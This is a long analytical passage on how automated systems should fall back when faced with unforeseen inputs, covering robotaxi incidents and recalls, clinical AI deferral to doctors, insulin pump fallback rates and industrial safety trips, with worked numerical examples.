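The choice of manoeuvre also determines which parts of the car must survive a fault. In *From Safety-Driven Redundancy to Value-Driven Architecture*, Ferreira and Fallahi (2026) assign each fault one of three policies: continue normally, keep driving in a degraded mode, or perform only a minimal risk manoeuvre. The same broken sensor may be tolerable under the last policy but not under the other two. They rate a damaged car by its weakest necessary part, so excellent cameras cannot make up for failing steering. They also check each direction around the car separately. A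 car whose sensors no longer cover its right side, for instance, may be unable to pull onto a right-hand shoulder safely, even if many other sensors still work. The vehicle they analyse is invented, so the results demonstrate the method but do not show how much redundancy a real car needs.

### What the rules require

UN Regulation 157, which covers cars that keep their lane automatically but still have a driver, is unusually specific about the manoeuvre. If the driver does not respond to a request to take over, the car must slow to a standstill, normally at no more than 4 metres per second squared. Rules for driverless cars mostly set a standard for the result. The EU's 2022 rules for fully automated vehicles define the manoeuvre as aiming to minimise risk by stopping the vehicle in a safe condition. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 sets the standard of "careful and competent human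 drivers", and the newer UN regulation for systems that do not rely on a driver uses a similar one.

A competent driver would sometimes stop in lane and sometimes drive slowly to the next exit, so these standards leave the choice of manoeuvre to the developer, much as ISO 21448 and UL 4600 do. A competent-driver standard can also be hard to apply to an unforeseen input, because people may disagree about what a competent driver would have done, especially if few drivers have been in that situation.

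California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which licenses driverless cars in the state, adopted new rules on 28 April 2026 (California DMV, *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*, 2026). Driverless cars can now receive citations for traffic violations, according to ABC7 News' *Driverless cars can now get citations* (2026). Local emergency officials can also declare a temporary zone that driverless cars must not enter. Any car already inside must leave, Sierra Daily News reported.

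The duty to leave can conflict with a minimal risk manoeuvre. Suppose officials close an area because of a wildfire, and smoke blocks the sensors of a car already inside. The car's fallback is to stop, but the rule requires it to drive out. If it really cannot see, stopping is probably right, and the penalties for breaking the rule depend on the circumstances. But the stopped car may block a fire engine, which is the sort of problem such closures are presumably meant to prevent.

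### When the fallback does the harm

A prepared fallback can be dangerous in a situation it was not designed for, as a collision in San Francisco on 2 October 2023 showed. A human driver hit a woman who was crossing the road and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise. The Cruise car braked hard, hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over with her underneath, dragging her about 6 metres at up to 7.7 mph. Its software had classified the crash as a side impact, for which the programmed response was to move out of traffic.

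Pulling over after a minor scrape is sensible because it clears the lane, and San Francisco officials had complained for months about robotaxis that stood in traffic. But it is safe only if nobody is under the car or caught against it, and Cruise's software had not established that. The car had already stopped before it began to pull over, so staying there would have been much better.

California suspended Cruise's driverless permits that month. Cruise recalled 950 cars in November 2023 and changed their software so they would stay stopped after a crash of this kind. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business a year later.

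A car that has been hit on a railway crossing ought to move, so staying put is not always right either. A reasonable rule would be to stay still after any impact until there is positive evidence that nobody is underneath, unless staying is clearly more dangerous than moving. A car following this rule would not have to identify the type of collision, which Cruise's software got wrong. It would sometimes block a lane unnecessarily, but that is much less harmful than a second injury.

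### Robotaxis in closed freeway lanes

Waymo's cars repeatedly entered closed freeway lanes in 2026. The company described the early cases in a recall filing to NHTSA, the US road safety regulator (*Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035*, 2026). In Phoenix, Waymo cars drove past ramp-closure signs into planned roadworks once on 11 April and five times on 19 April. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into freeway lanes where construction was under way. One passenger told reporters that the car "started freaking out" as the lanes merged (The Washington Times, 2026).

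Waymo restricted freeway driving after both sets of events. It began updating the software on 16 June, resumed freeway driving on 25 June and finished the update on 29 June, but the problem recurred in the autumn.

| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| 1 October to 6 November | Waymo cars enter closed freeway lanes eight times |
| 5 November | Three cars enter a construction closure on US 101 near Burlingame |
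| 6 November | A car tries to pass police who are slowing traffic on Interstate 280; Waymo updates its software |
| 9 November | Three cars enter coned-off freeway lanes |
| 11 November | California bars Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways |
| 17 November | The ban becomes public, and Waymo confirms that it has restricted freeway driving in its other markets too |
| 19 November | Waymo files two recalls |

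*Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) gives the count of eight and the date of 9 November, and *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (Associated Press, 2026) gives the date of the Burlingame closure. If both dates are right, the three Burlingame entries are among the eight, and the three on 9 November are separate. It is also possible that one date is wrong and both refer to the same three cars.

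*Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) quotes the November recall filing, which describes the 6 November update as meant to "reduce exposure to closed freeway lanes" and dates the last three entries to a few days after it. By that account, the update was not enough. Three entries cannot show whether it helped at all, because the filing does not give the number of closures the cars passed correctly before and after the update.

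A DMV spokesperson told KQED, in *'Hazard to Public Safety'*, that the incidents followed "prior restrictions and corrective actions" after the events of May. Paoletto (2026) reports in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* that the order took effect on 11 November. To have it lifted, Waymo must show that its cars reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards, according to Potter in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. The DMV has set no timetable.

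One of the two recalls of 19 November concerns closed freeway lanes. Waymo was still working on the remedy when Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) appeared, and the cars stay off freeways until then. The other recall concerns police officers and others who direct traffic by hand. Waymo completed the update for it on 6 November, before filing the recall.

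Reports of these recalls give different numbers of vehicles. The June recall covered 3,871 cars, all with the fifth-generation driving system and able to use freeways without a driver. The two November recalls covered the same 4,488 cars, which had the fifth- or sixth-generation system and were apparently the whole fleet. The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis* mentions a report that also gives 3,871 for November, which is almost certainly the June figure repeated by mistake.

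### Missing a closure or misjudging it

A car can enter a closed lane because it doesn't recognise the closure, or because it recognises the closure but gives something else priority. Waymo attributes the Phoenix entries to a failure to recognise the signs. It says the seven Bay Area cars failed to recognise the construction zone, "inappropriately" put more weight on avoiding other freeway hazards, or both.

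The second cause could arise at a merge. If a planner assigns a penalty of 50 to entering a coned-off lane and 80 to staying close to a lorry that is drifting over, the car will enter the coned-off lane, and better cameras won't change that. Engineers can often tell which cause was responsible by replaying the recorded drive in simulation with the closure correctly labelled. If the simulated car still enters the lane, the fault is in its priorities.

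Several of Waymo's other problems seem to have begun after the car had recognised what was in front of it.

| Event | Did the car recognise the situation? | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| Closed ramps in Phoenix, April | No | Drove past the signs |
| Coned-off lanes in the Bay Area, May | Unclear | Drove between the cones |
| Flooded lanes on faster roads | Yes, as possibly impassable | Slowed but did not stop |
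| School buses with flashing lights | Yes, since it stopped or began to stop | Set off again too early |

The flood case in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) is the clearest example of a car recognizing a hazard and then making the wrong choice. The car slowed down, which gave it time to stop before the water, but it kept going.

Two rules may conflict in the school bus case. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo says it designed its cars to avoid impeding priority vehicles. A car that gives this rule too much weight might move off to make room while children are still crossing. Claims Journal reported that most of the violations NHTSA is now investigating happened after Waymo said it had deployed an update to fix the problem.

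Waymo's June remedy addressed both possible causes of the freeway entries by improving recognition of construction zones and giving them a higher priority. It also made the cars slow down when they detect that they *may* be in one. Slowing down seems the most useful change for unforeseen layouts, but it only helps once a car has detected some sign of a possible construction zone. The autumn entries show that the remedy was insufficient, but the published accounts do not separate them by cause, so it remains unclear which part fell short.

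### Waymo's crash record

Waymo replies that its cars are much safer than human drivers overall. Its figures, as reported by Potter, show 95% fewer serious crashes and 82% fewer crashes that cause injury. The company called the freeway episodes "largely isolated incidents" and said that there were no collisions or injuries in the closures. It described the November recalls as standard steps in its approach to safety.

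These are strong figures, but an average over many millions of miles can hide a serious weakness in rare conditions. Suppose 0.1% of a fleet's miles run past freeway roadworks, and its cars cause injuries there at ten times the human rate. If their rate everywhere else is 82% below the human rate, the overall reduction is still 81%. The real risk near roadworks could be far lower, since none of the roughly two dozen known entries injured anyone, but that is too few entries to rule out a serious danger to the people working in those lanes.

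Because of the ban, some passengers who would have taken a robotaxi on the freeway will ride with a human driver instead, and if Waymo's safety advantage also holds on freeways, a few more of them will be hurt. But construction workers get no benefit from the service, have not agreed to the risk, and rely on the cones to keep cars out of areas where they may be standing. On balance, the DMV's decision looks reasonable, especially as Waymo can still carry passengers on city streets and test on freeways with trained staff behind the wheel.

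### Who has authority over the road

The remaining recall followed a collision where a police officer was directing traffic. According to Claims Journal, a Waymo car followed the officer's directions, and the collision happened after something briefly hid the officer from view. Rivers describes the defect as a failure to stay stopped for hand signals. The software probably relied on the traffic light again once the officer was out of sight.

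In most places, an officer's directions legally override traffic signals. The difficulty for the car is judging whether the person in the road has authority, whether the gesture is meant for this car, and whether the direction still applies a few seconds later.

The certainty the car needs depends on what the gesture asks it to do. Suppose, with invented numbers, that someone waves the car through a red light. If this person has authority, the cross traffic is waiting, and ignoring them does 3 units of harm through delay. If they have none, driving on carries a 5% chance of a crash that would do 1,000 units of harm, an expected harm of 50. With a probability p that the person has authority, the car should go only if

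50(1 − p) < 3p

which requires p to be above 94%. Now suppose the same person holds up a hand at a green light. If they have authority, cross traffic may be moving, and driving on has an expected harm of 50. If they have none, stopping wastes 3. The car should therefore stop whenever p is above 6%.

The same reasoning applies when the officer disappears behind a van. If the chance that the last instruction still applies halves roughly every 10 seconds, the car should stop acting on an instruction to go in under a second, but keep obeying an instruction to stop for about 41 seconds.

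This policy's weakness is that anyone in a yellow jacket can delay a robotaxi. The car could ask a remote operator to check, but the operator may be wrong, as with the school bus in Austin, or unavailable, as in the San Francisco power cut. California's emergency zones avoid the problem because the order goes to the company through an official channel and the car does not have to judge whether a uniform is genuine, but they are too slow to help when an officer has just stepped into a junction.

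Police can also direct traffic with a patrol car. In a traffic break, as Hogan explains in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, a patrol car with its lights on weaves slowly across all the lanes so that nobody can pass, usually to clear the road ahead for people removing debris or dealing with an accident. During a traffic break on Interstate 280 on 6 November, a Waymo car tried to get past by briefly moving onto the shoulder, where a car in doubt might be expected to stop. An officer swerved in front of it to make it slow down.

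Hogan remembers being confused by his first traffic break and staying behind the police anyway. He did not need to know the manoeuvre's name or purpose. Developers could similarly program a car never to pass a police vehicle that has its lights on and is moving across the lanes. Waymo's June update improved the response to emergency vehicles, but, according to the NHTSA filing, only when the car detects that it may be in a construction zone. The update may well not have covered a traffic break on an open freeway.

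Hogan also asks what a robotaxi should do if police divert it onto a highway it is not allowed to use. Obeying would break the terms of its permit and put it where the regulator considers it dangerous, but refusing would block the diversion. Neither order clearly overrides the other, because the officer has authority over the traffic at that moment and the regulator has authority over the car. Since the conflict is easy to foresee, Waymo and the DMV could agree beforehand on what the car should do, perhaps pull over before the ramp and wait for a human.

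### Remote driving and the edge of the domain

An automated car can handle roadworks and diversions by handing control to a remote driver. Brettin and colleagues examine what could go wrong with this approach. In their example, an automated car reaches a construction site outside its operational design domain (ODD). It calls a remote operator, who guides it through and then hands control back.

If the connection fails halfway, the operator can no longer control the car, and the automated system is somewhere its developers never designed it to drive, so they cannot count on it to perform a minimal risk manoeuvre. The car might hit a worker, or brake as hard as it can and cause a rear-end crash. A car is supposed to start its fallback when it leaves its ODD, but that trigger doesn't help here because the car left on purpose before the connection failed.

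Companies mostly decide where to allow remote driving based on network quality. Brettin and colleagues consider this a poor basis for safety because a sufficiently reliable connection is almost impossible to guarantee. They propose allowing remote driving only where the car can perform a minimal risk manoeuvre by itself, using a system built solely for that purpose. A lost connection then ends the trip but should not cause an accident.

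The proposal is harder to carry out at high speed. Suppose the dedicated system takes half a second to detect that the connection has gone and then brakes at 4 metres per second squared. A car driving through a site at 5 metres per second (11 mph) stops within 6 metres, so the system only has to check a short strip of road. At 25 metres per second (56 mph), the car needs 91 metres to stop, so the system has to check much more road and account for the traffic behind, which comes closer to building a second automated driver.

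The dedicated system would still need a trigger, and a car that leaves its domain without detecting the boundary doesn't provide one. The software in the cars that drove past the closure signs in Phoenix apparently treated the ramp as an ordinary one, so it would not have stopped the cars or called for help even with a perfect connection and a perfect fallback.

Waymo's June remedy partly addressed this with operational changes to identify planned construction zones beforehand, so the car does not depend on reading the signs. This should work for closures that a road agency has scheduled, but not for a lane that a police officer has just coned off.

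## Clinical systems: deferring to a clinician and keeping treatment going

Medical software that reads scans can usually withhold its answer and pass the image to a doctor, whereas a car that cannot interpret a coned-off lane has to act within seconds. The image does not change while it waits, and an hour's delay does little harm unless the patient is in immediate danger. A device that controls treatment, such as an insulin pump or an anaesthesia machine, cannot withhold its output in the same way, because giving no drug also affects the patient.

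### When a diagnostic model should refer a case

Withholding an answer is called the *reject option*. C. K. Chow worked out the best rule for it in papers of 1957 and 1970, for machines that read printed characters. If a right answer costs nothing, the program should refer a case whenever

chance of error > cost of a referral / cost of an error

Suppose an error does 100 units of harm and a referral does 5, mostly by taking up a clinician's time. The program should then refer every case in which its chance of error exceeds 5%. The expected harm from answering is 3 units when the chance of error is 3% and 8 units when it is 8%, so the program should answer the first case and refer the second.

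In medicine, some errors are usually much worse than others. Suppose missing a tumour carries a loss of 500, a needless follow-up 20 and a referral to a clinician 5. If the program's estimated probability of a tumour is p, answering "no tumour" has an expected loss of 500p and answering "tumour" has an expected loss of 20(1 − p). Both exceed 5 when p is between 1% and 75%, so the program should refer any scan in that range. It should refer a scan that is 98% likely to be clear, but can report a tumour that is only 80% likely.

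The simple rule also assumes that the clinician is always right. If the clinician gets 4% of such cases wrong, the expected loss from a referral is 9, and the threshold rises to 9%. For a rare disease that the clinician misjudges 20% of the time, the threshold rises to 25%. The program therefore needs an estimate of the clinician's errors as well as its own. *Learning to defer* trains a second model, called a rejector, to compare the two. The rejector learns from past cases with a known correct answer, and sends each new case to the program or the clinician, whichever is likely to handle it with the lower total loss.

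### Learning to defer on real X-rays

Most tests of this method have used simulated doctors, but *Learning to Defer with Guidance on Real World Medical Data* (Sun, Strong and Noble, 2026) used the judgements of real ones. Its main data set contains 324 chest X-rays. Up to ten radiologists had judged how likely various diseases were, with and without help from an AI model. Because different radiologists had read different images, the researchers pooled their answers to represent a single average reader. They used the 14 findings that the AI model also covered, such as an enlarged heart or fluid around the lungs.

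The AI model alone was right 92.0% of the time, the radiologists alone 91.9%, and the radiologists with AI help 92.3%. Ordinary learning to defer, which chose between the AI model and an unaided radiologist, reached 92.0%, no better than the AI model alone. Sun and colleagues then let the rejector send a case to a radiologist together with the AI model's suggestion. Accuracy rose to 97.5%, with 38.2% of cases going to a human.

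This large gain does not show that the rejector could identify difficult cases. A rejector given only the disease in question, without the image or the AI model's output, also scored 97.5%, and adding the image lowered its score. The rejector had apparently learned which reader was best at each disease, so it would treat an X-ray from an unfamiliar scanner like any other.

The method may also save less work than the 38.2% suggests, because the rejector decides separately for each finding. If it sends five of the 14 findings to a human, a radiologist still has to open every X-ray, but has fewer findings to assess.

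Accuracy reached 98.8% and 96.9% on two larger data sets, but for these the researchers simulated both the AI model and the AI-assisted radiologists by flipping correct answers at rates that depended on the disease. The simulated data therefore had much of the pattern that such a rejector exploits built into it. Real clinicians' performance also varies from hour to hour, which *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026) addresses.

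### Unfamiliar patients and scanners

Developers estimate a model's chance of error by checking its answers on past cases. Suppose a model estimates a 3% chance of error on 1,000 scans from a familiar scanner, and 30 of its answers are wrong. Keeping these scans causes 3,000 units of harm, while referring them to a clinician would have caused 5,000. The hospital then buys a new scanner. The model's estimate is still 3%, but 30% of its answers are wrong, so keeping 1,000 of these scans causes 30,000 units of harm. Under the rule, the system would still keep them, because the rule uses the 3% estimate.

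A change of scanner can make a model perform much worse. *A systematic evaluation of grayscale conversion methods for mitigating color variation* tested models that grade how abnormal the cells on a tissue slide look. On images from a different scanner, the standard colour model's F1 score fell from 0.71 to 0.39 for moderate abnormality and from 0.44 to 0.14 for severe abnormality. Some models that first converted the images to greyscale did much better on the severe cases, scoring 0.37 and 0.45.

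*Conformal prediction* lets a model return a set of possible diagnoses that contains the right one in, say, 95% of cases, but this guarantee holds only if new cases resemble those that the developers used to calibrate it. *Implementing trust in non-small cell lung cancer diagnosis* describes TRUECAM, a system that therefore adds a detector for out-of-distribution (unfamiliar) slides. The detector scored an unfamiliar slide as stranger than a familiar one 96% of the time. With the threshold set so that 90% of its flags were correct, it caught 91.9% of the unfamiliar slides. The researchers chose the mix of slides, and fewer of the flags would be correct in a hospital where unfamiliar slides are rarer.

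*Enhancing online adaptive radiotherapy with uncertainty based segmentation error and out-of-distribution detection* reports an even better result, perfect separation of familiar from unfamiliar MRI scans. These figures are far better than those for the small pictures of animals and house numbers, but a hospital cannot choose how much its unfamiliar images will differ from the familiar ones.

When a diagnostic model detects that a case is unlike its training data, it should withhold its answer and refer the case to a clinician. It can do this without identifying whether the cause is a new scanner, a rare disease or a mislabelled slide, as long as a clinician is available to take the case.

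### What a treatment device needs as a fallback

A *closed-loop* device measures something in the patient's body, adjusts the treatment to bring it closer to a target, and measures again. The international standard for these devices, IEC 60601-1-10, applies to every type of controller, including neural networks. IEC (2020) acknowledges in the introduction that classical software validation may not keep the risks acceptable in all clinical conditions. According to *closed loop systems*, a summary by the consultancy Johner Institute, manufacturers must specify how the device behaves in normal and worst-case conditions, analyse possible disturbances and, where necessary, limit what the device can deliver.

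The US Food and Drug Administration recommends following the standard's clause on fallback modes. Its *Technical Considerations for Medical Devices with Physiologic Closed-Loop Control Technology* (2023) defines a fallback mode as the state a device enters when it stops operating because it has detected a fault. If a sensor disconnects, for example, the device can alert the user and continue to deliver the drug at a predetermined level. It should report why it switched, how much drug it has given and how to fix the problem. Before automatic control resumes, it should prompt the user to enter any treatment given in the meantime, so that it does not exceed a dose limit.

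The FDA also suggests fixed limits on the rate of delivery, the total dose and how quickly the rate can change. For instance, a machine that mixes oxygen with anaesthetic gas should never deliver less than 21% oxygen. The guidance is not binding, and it lets the manufacturer set the predetermined level, much as SACE lets the developer set the minimum risk strategy. If a fallback requires a response from the user, the FDA recommends that manufacturers allow for the user's reaction time and training, and verify that users can carry out the task.

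A fallback mode that starts when the device detects a fault will not start if the fault looks like normal data. For example, surgeons often cut tissue with an electric current, which can disturb the brain-wave signal that some anaesthesia machines rely on. If the disturbed signal looks like a waking patient's, the machine may give more anaesthetic.

Successful control can also hide a problem. If a device keeps a bleeding patient's blood pressure steady by giving more and more of a drug, the ordinary monitor raises no alarm because the pressure is normal. The FDA therefore recommends showing users the past and present dose, with alarms where necessary. An anaesthetist in the room can act on that information within seconds, but a person with an insulin pump may be asleep and unable to respond.

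### What an insulin pump does without readings

The Omnipod 5 is an insulin pump that the user wears on the skin. A separate glucose sensor normally sends it a reading every five minutes, and the pump then raises, lowers or pauses the insulin. The user guide from Omnipod sets out what happens when the readings stop:

1. For the first 20 minutes, the pump stays in its normal automated mode.
2. It then enters a state called "Limited". Every five minutes, it compares the rate that the user has programmed for manual use with a rate calculated from recent insulin use, and delivers the lower of the two.
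3. If the pump had already paused the insulin, it continues the pause, but for no more than an hour in total. It then resumes at the lower rate.
4. After an hour without readings, it sounds an alarm, which repeats every 15 minutes until the user acknowledges it and every hour until the readings return.
5. Once they return, automatic adjustment resumes.

Other pumps work in broadly the same way (Tandem Diabetes Care, *Using Personal Profiles with Control-IQ Technology*; MiniMed, *Returning to SmartGuard feature*; Medtronic, *Safe Basal*).

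| Pump | Rate without readings | If the readings do not return |
|---|---|---|
| Omnipod 5 | Lower of the manual rate and one based on recent use | Continues, with repeated alarms |
| Tandem with Control-IQ | Manual rate, up to 3 units an hour, after 20 minutes | Continues |
| MiniMed 780G | Rate based on past delivery | May leave automated control after 4 hours |
| MiniMed 770G | Constant rate based on past delivery | Switches to manual mode after 90 minutes |

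A false reading is more dangerous than a missing one, because the pump may act on it. Omnipod warns that falsely high readings can cause an overdose of insulin, leading to seizures, unconsciousness or death. Known causes include the cancer drug hydroxyurea, which can raise the readings of one brand of sensor, and large doses of vitamin C, which can raise those of another. In its guide, Omnipod tells people who take either one not to use the system with the affected sensor. But a new medicine with the same effect would be an especially dangerous unforeseen input, because the pump would receive a wrong number that looked plausible.

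The Omnipod 5 checks whether glucose responds to what the pump does, which is its one defence that does not depend on knowing the cause of a problem. If the pump has delivered its maximum for some time and the reading has hardly fallen, or has paused the insulin and the reading has hardly risen, it prompts the user to check their blood with a separate meter and enters the Limited state. This response is reasonable whether the cause is a faulty sensor, a leaking tube or an illness. The check would miss a sensor whose readings are 60 too high but still rise and fall normally.

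### Stopping, holding the last rate or using a preset one

A simple calculation shows why none of these pumps stops or keeps delivering at its last rate. Suppose a sleeping person needs 0.8 units of insulin an hour to keep their glucose steady, and each extra unit lowers it by 50 mg/dL. Their glucose is 180 mg/dL, the top of the usual target range of 70 to 180, and the pump has just raised delivery to 2 units an hour to bring it down. Then the sensor fails for four hours. The last column assumes that all the insulin takes effect and ignores the body's own corrections.

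| Response | Rate (units/hour) | Surplus or shortfall (units) | Resulting glucose (mg/dL) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | 0 | −3.2 | 340 |
| Hold the last rate | 2.0 | +4.8 | Dangerously low after about 2 hours |
| Preset rate, nearly right | 0.9 | +0.4 | 160 |
| Preset rate, badly out of date | 1.6 | +3.2 | 20, which could be fatal |
| Lower of 1.6 and a recent-use rate of 0.7 | 0.7 | −0.4 | 200 |

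Stopping insulin delivery is more dangerous than one would judge from the 340 alone. *Using technology to support diabetes care in hospital*, a set of British guidelines, notes that people on pumps usually take no long-acting insulin. Any interruption can therefore quickly lead to ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acids in the blood. An Austrian position paper, *Open-source technology in the treatment of people living with diabetes mellitus*, gives this risk as the reason for returning to a stored rate, and advises frequent glucose checks while the pump is not adjusting itself.

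Holding the last rate goes wrong because it was a correction meant to last only until the next reading. If the last action was a pause, holding it would stop insulin delivery, which is why there is a one-hour limit. For someone at 65 mg/dL, an hour without insulin leaves them 0.8 units short, enough to raise their glucose to about 105. If a large mealtime dose is still taking effect, an hour may not raise it enough, and the pump has no reading to detect this.

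The preset rate is usually the best of the three, but it is safe only if it is set correctly, and the user may not have reviewed it for months. *Toward a Personalized Basal Tuner for Detecting Basal Rate Inaccuracies* warns that a badly set rate can expose patients to persistently high or low glucose when automatic control fails. It also cites evidence that people's insulin needs depart from the expected daily pattern in unexpected ways about as often as in expected ones. Automation can make this worse by hiding errors. While the Omnipod 5 adjusts insulin automatically, the manual programme has no effect on its algorithm, so an error in the programme causes no trouble until the sensor fails.

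Taking the lower of two rates handles this well. It protects against one rate being too high, and if one is too low, the patient's glucose rises over several hours instead of falling low enough to risk unconsciousness. Tandem's limit of 3 units an hour gives much weaker protection because it allows every rate in the table.

### When nobody is free to answer

Referral requires clinicians with time to spare, and many hospitals have few. *A novel statistical framework for quantifying risks and benefits of AI automation* cites a study in which the workload of on-call emergency radiologists quadrupled between 2006 and 2020. Suppose a hospital takes 400 scans a day and its radiologists can read 120 of them. If a model refers 38% of the scans, the radiologists receive 152 a day, so the backlog grows by 32 scans a day and reaches 224 after a week.

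Chow's rule can account for the queue. If delays raise the penalty for a referral from 5 to 20, the referral threshold rises from 5% to 20%, and the model answers more cases itself. This is sensible for familiar images because the model's error estimates are reasonably good for them. For images that an OOD detector has flagged, the estimates may be worthless, so the hospital should keep those images in the queue however long it gets, and move the most urgent patients to the front.

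A new scanner could make every image unfamiliar to the model at once. All 400 scans would then go to people who can read only 120, much as the San Francisco power cut sent every car's request to the same few operators. But the hospital knows when the scanner will arrive and can test the model on it first.

At night, there may be a doctor on duty but no radiologist. Sun and colleagues suggest that their method could identify the cases that an available clinician can safely read with AI guidance. They did not test it with such clinicians.

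Even a clinician who is present may respond late or dismiss the alert. In a 2015 study, Christopher Bonafide and colleagues filmed nurses at a children's hospital and judged that 87% of patient-monitor alarms in intensive care, and 99% on an ordinary ward, needed no action. Nurses responded more slowly to an alarm when they had faced more of these unnecessary ones in the previous two hours. Too few alarms can also slow people down. The FDA warns of complacency, in which users check a device less often because they believe it is accurate.

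It is harder to tell whether clinicians are wrong to dismiss an alert. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* describes a breast-screening programme in which AI marked some examinations as normal and raised a "safety net" alert on others. Radiologists spent less time on the examinations marked normal, which left more time for the rest. They also rejected some alerts, which may have spared healthy women further tests or missed early cancers. The researchers plan to find out by following up over two to three years.

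The safest assumption for a treatment device is that nobody will answer its alarms. The Omnipod 5 waits an hour before its first alarm about missing readings, presumably because many gaps end by themselves and users would soon ignore a pump that woke them for each one. Someone who then sleeps through the alarms may spend eight hours on the fallback rate. At 0.7 units an hour, the person in the example would end the night 0.8 units short, with glucose about 40 mg/dL higher than otherwise. At the outdated preset rate of 1.6 units an hour, they would have received 6.4 units too many.

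## Industrial systems: when shutting down is itself a hazard

An insulin pump has to keep working when nobody answers its alarms, but most industrial plants have a separate system that shuts them down if a measurement reaches a dangerous level. Engineers adopted this rule long before learned controllers existed, and it handles many unforeseen inputs very well. It works less well for plants and robots that are dangerous when they stop.

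### Separate systems that stop a plant

A chemical plant normally has a control system, which continuously adjusts valves and pumps to keep the process running as intended, and a safety system, which acts only when a measurement passes a set limit. The safety system then *trips* the plant, forcing it into a defined safe state, for example by closing the fuel valve. According to HSE's *Control systems*, guidance from Britain's workplace safety regulator, a trip should not normally reset itself, so the plant stays stopped until someone decides to restart it.

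The standard IEC 61508 covers electronic safety systems in any industry. IEC 61511 adapts it for companies that design and use such systems in the process industries, which include chemicals, oil and gas, and non-nuclear power. Developers analyse each hazard, decide how much of the risk the safety system must remove, and set a matching integrity level, which limits how often the safety function may fail. IEC's *Functional safety* (2016), which contains the current requirements of IEC 61511, puts inherently safe design ahead of these steps. For instance, a plant that stores very little of a toxic chemical needs less protection against leaks.

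Companies usually keep the control system and the safety system physically separate. Engineers change the control system far more often, as the 61508 Association (2023) points out, and separation stops a mistake in one of those changes from disabling the trip.

The trip can deal with unforeseen inputs because it does not need to recognise them. Suppose a switch near the top of a petrol tank closes the inlet valve when the petrol reaches it. The level might be too high because a gauge has stuck, an operator has chosen the wrong tank or a learned controller has misread a delivery schedule. The switch responds the same way to all of these, and to causes nobody has thought of, because each can make the tank overflow only by raising the level. Designers therefore have to list only the ways the tank can do harm.

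Safety switches can also fail. At the Buncefield oil depot in England in December 2005, a tank's gauge stuck and its independent high-level switch failed because nobody had fitted the padlock that held the switch's test lever in its working position. Petrol overflowed, and the vapour exploded. IEC (2003) calls such errors systematic failures and accepts that engineers cannot quantify them statistically, because "the events leading to them cannot easily be predicted". An integrity level is therefore only partly based on measurement.

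A trip also gives less protection if the control system often sets it off. Suppose a trip develops a dangerous fault once in 50 years on average, and staff test it every year. A fault lasts about six months before a test reveals it, so the trip is out of action 1% of the time. For a control system with no safety role, HSE lets companies claim no better than one dangerous failure in 100,000 hours, or about 11 years. If the control system fails that often, the tank overflows about once in 1,100 years.

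Now suppose that a learned controller replaces the old one and needs the trip once a week. Any fault in the trip then leads to an overflow within days, so the tank overflows about once in 50 years. This makes the plant more than 20 times as dangerous, even though the safety system hasn't changed. HSE draws a line at one demand a year. Above that rate, engineers have to judge a safety function by its failures per hour instead of per demand.

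### Chemical processes that need constant control

Designers can often make a shutdown work without power. Los Alamos National Laboratory defines *fail-safe* as reaching a safe state and remaining safe after a loss of energy. For example, springs can close a fuel valve and open a cooling valve if the compressed air holding them in position fails.

For some processes, however, IEC accepts that a safe state exists only while the process is continuously controlled, and that a plant may have to pass through several intermediate safe states first. HSE gives the examples of emergency cooling and injecting an inhibitor, a chemical that halts a reaction. It warns that these measures depend heavily on utilities such as electricity, and that one event can disable several of them at once.

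At the Arkema chemical plant in Crosby, Texas, in August 2017, staff stopped production before Hurricane Harvey arrived, but the organic peroxides in storage still had to be kept cold. Flooding cut off the mains power and then the backup power. The peroxides warmed up, decomposed and burned, and the authorities evacuated more than 200 people. An automatic shutdown could not have helped, because production had already stopped.

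The choice between tripping, holding and running at reduced output depends on how the plant will behave after each. Suppose a reactor runs at 90°C, its reaction releases 2 megawatts of heat, and its contents decompose violently at 130°C. Warming the contents by 1°C takes 50 megajoules. The vessel also holds enough unreacted material to warm the contents by another 30°C after the feed stops. Cooling normally removes all 2 megawatts, but it has fallen to 1.5 and the control system cannot identify the cause. The table starts from 90°C and ignores the way reactions speed up as they get hotter, which would shorten the times.

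| Response | If cooling stays at 1.5 megawatts | If cooling fails completely |
|---|---|---|
| Hold full output | Reaches 130°C in 67 minutes | Reaches 130°C in 17 minutes |
| Run at 60%, once the reaction has slowed to match | Cools slowly | Reaches 130°C in 28 minutes |
| Trip by stopping the feed | Cools | Warms to 120°C at most |

Holding is the worst choice, because the reactor gets hotter unless the problem clears by itself. Running at 60% is best if the cooling gets no worse, since it avoids the risks of a shutdown and restart. But only an early trip is safe in both columns. If the reactor trips at 100°C, the leftover material can still heat it to 130°C. A sensible design would reduce output as soon as the temperature drifts upwards and trip at about 95°C, whatever the cause.

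An unforeseen input can still defeat this limit. Suppose an impurity in the feed slows the reaction. The temperature drops a little, so nothing trips, while unreacted material builds up until there is enough to warm the vessel by 60°C if it reacts. If the reaction then picks up again and the feed stops at 95°C, the vessel can reach 155°C. The trip did not need to detect the impurity, but the engineers who chose its setting assumed they knew how much unreacted material would be left. A separate trip could compare the heat the feed should have released with the heat the cooling has removed. That would cover slow reactions whatever their cause.

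### Electricity supply

A power station usually disconnects itself from the grid to protect its equipment if the voltage or frequency passes a limit, but the grid may need it to stay connected. On 28 April 2025, the voltage rose across much of Spain and generators began to disconnect. Each loss tended to push the voltage higher, which caused more generators to disconnect. Within about a minute, mainland Spain and Portugal had lost power. Some generators apparently disconnected too early, but even those that disconnected correctly added to the problem for the rest. As with the Waymo cars in San Francisco's power cut, the problem was that many units followed the same rule at once.

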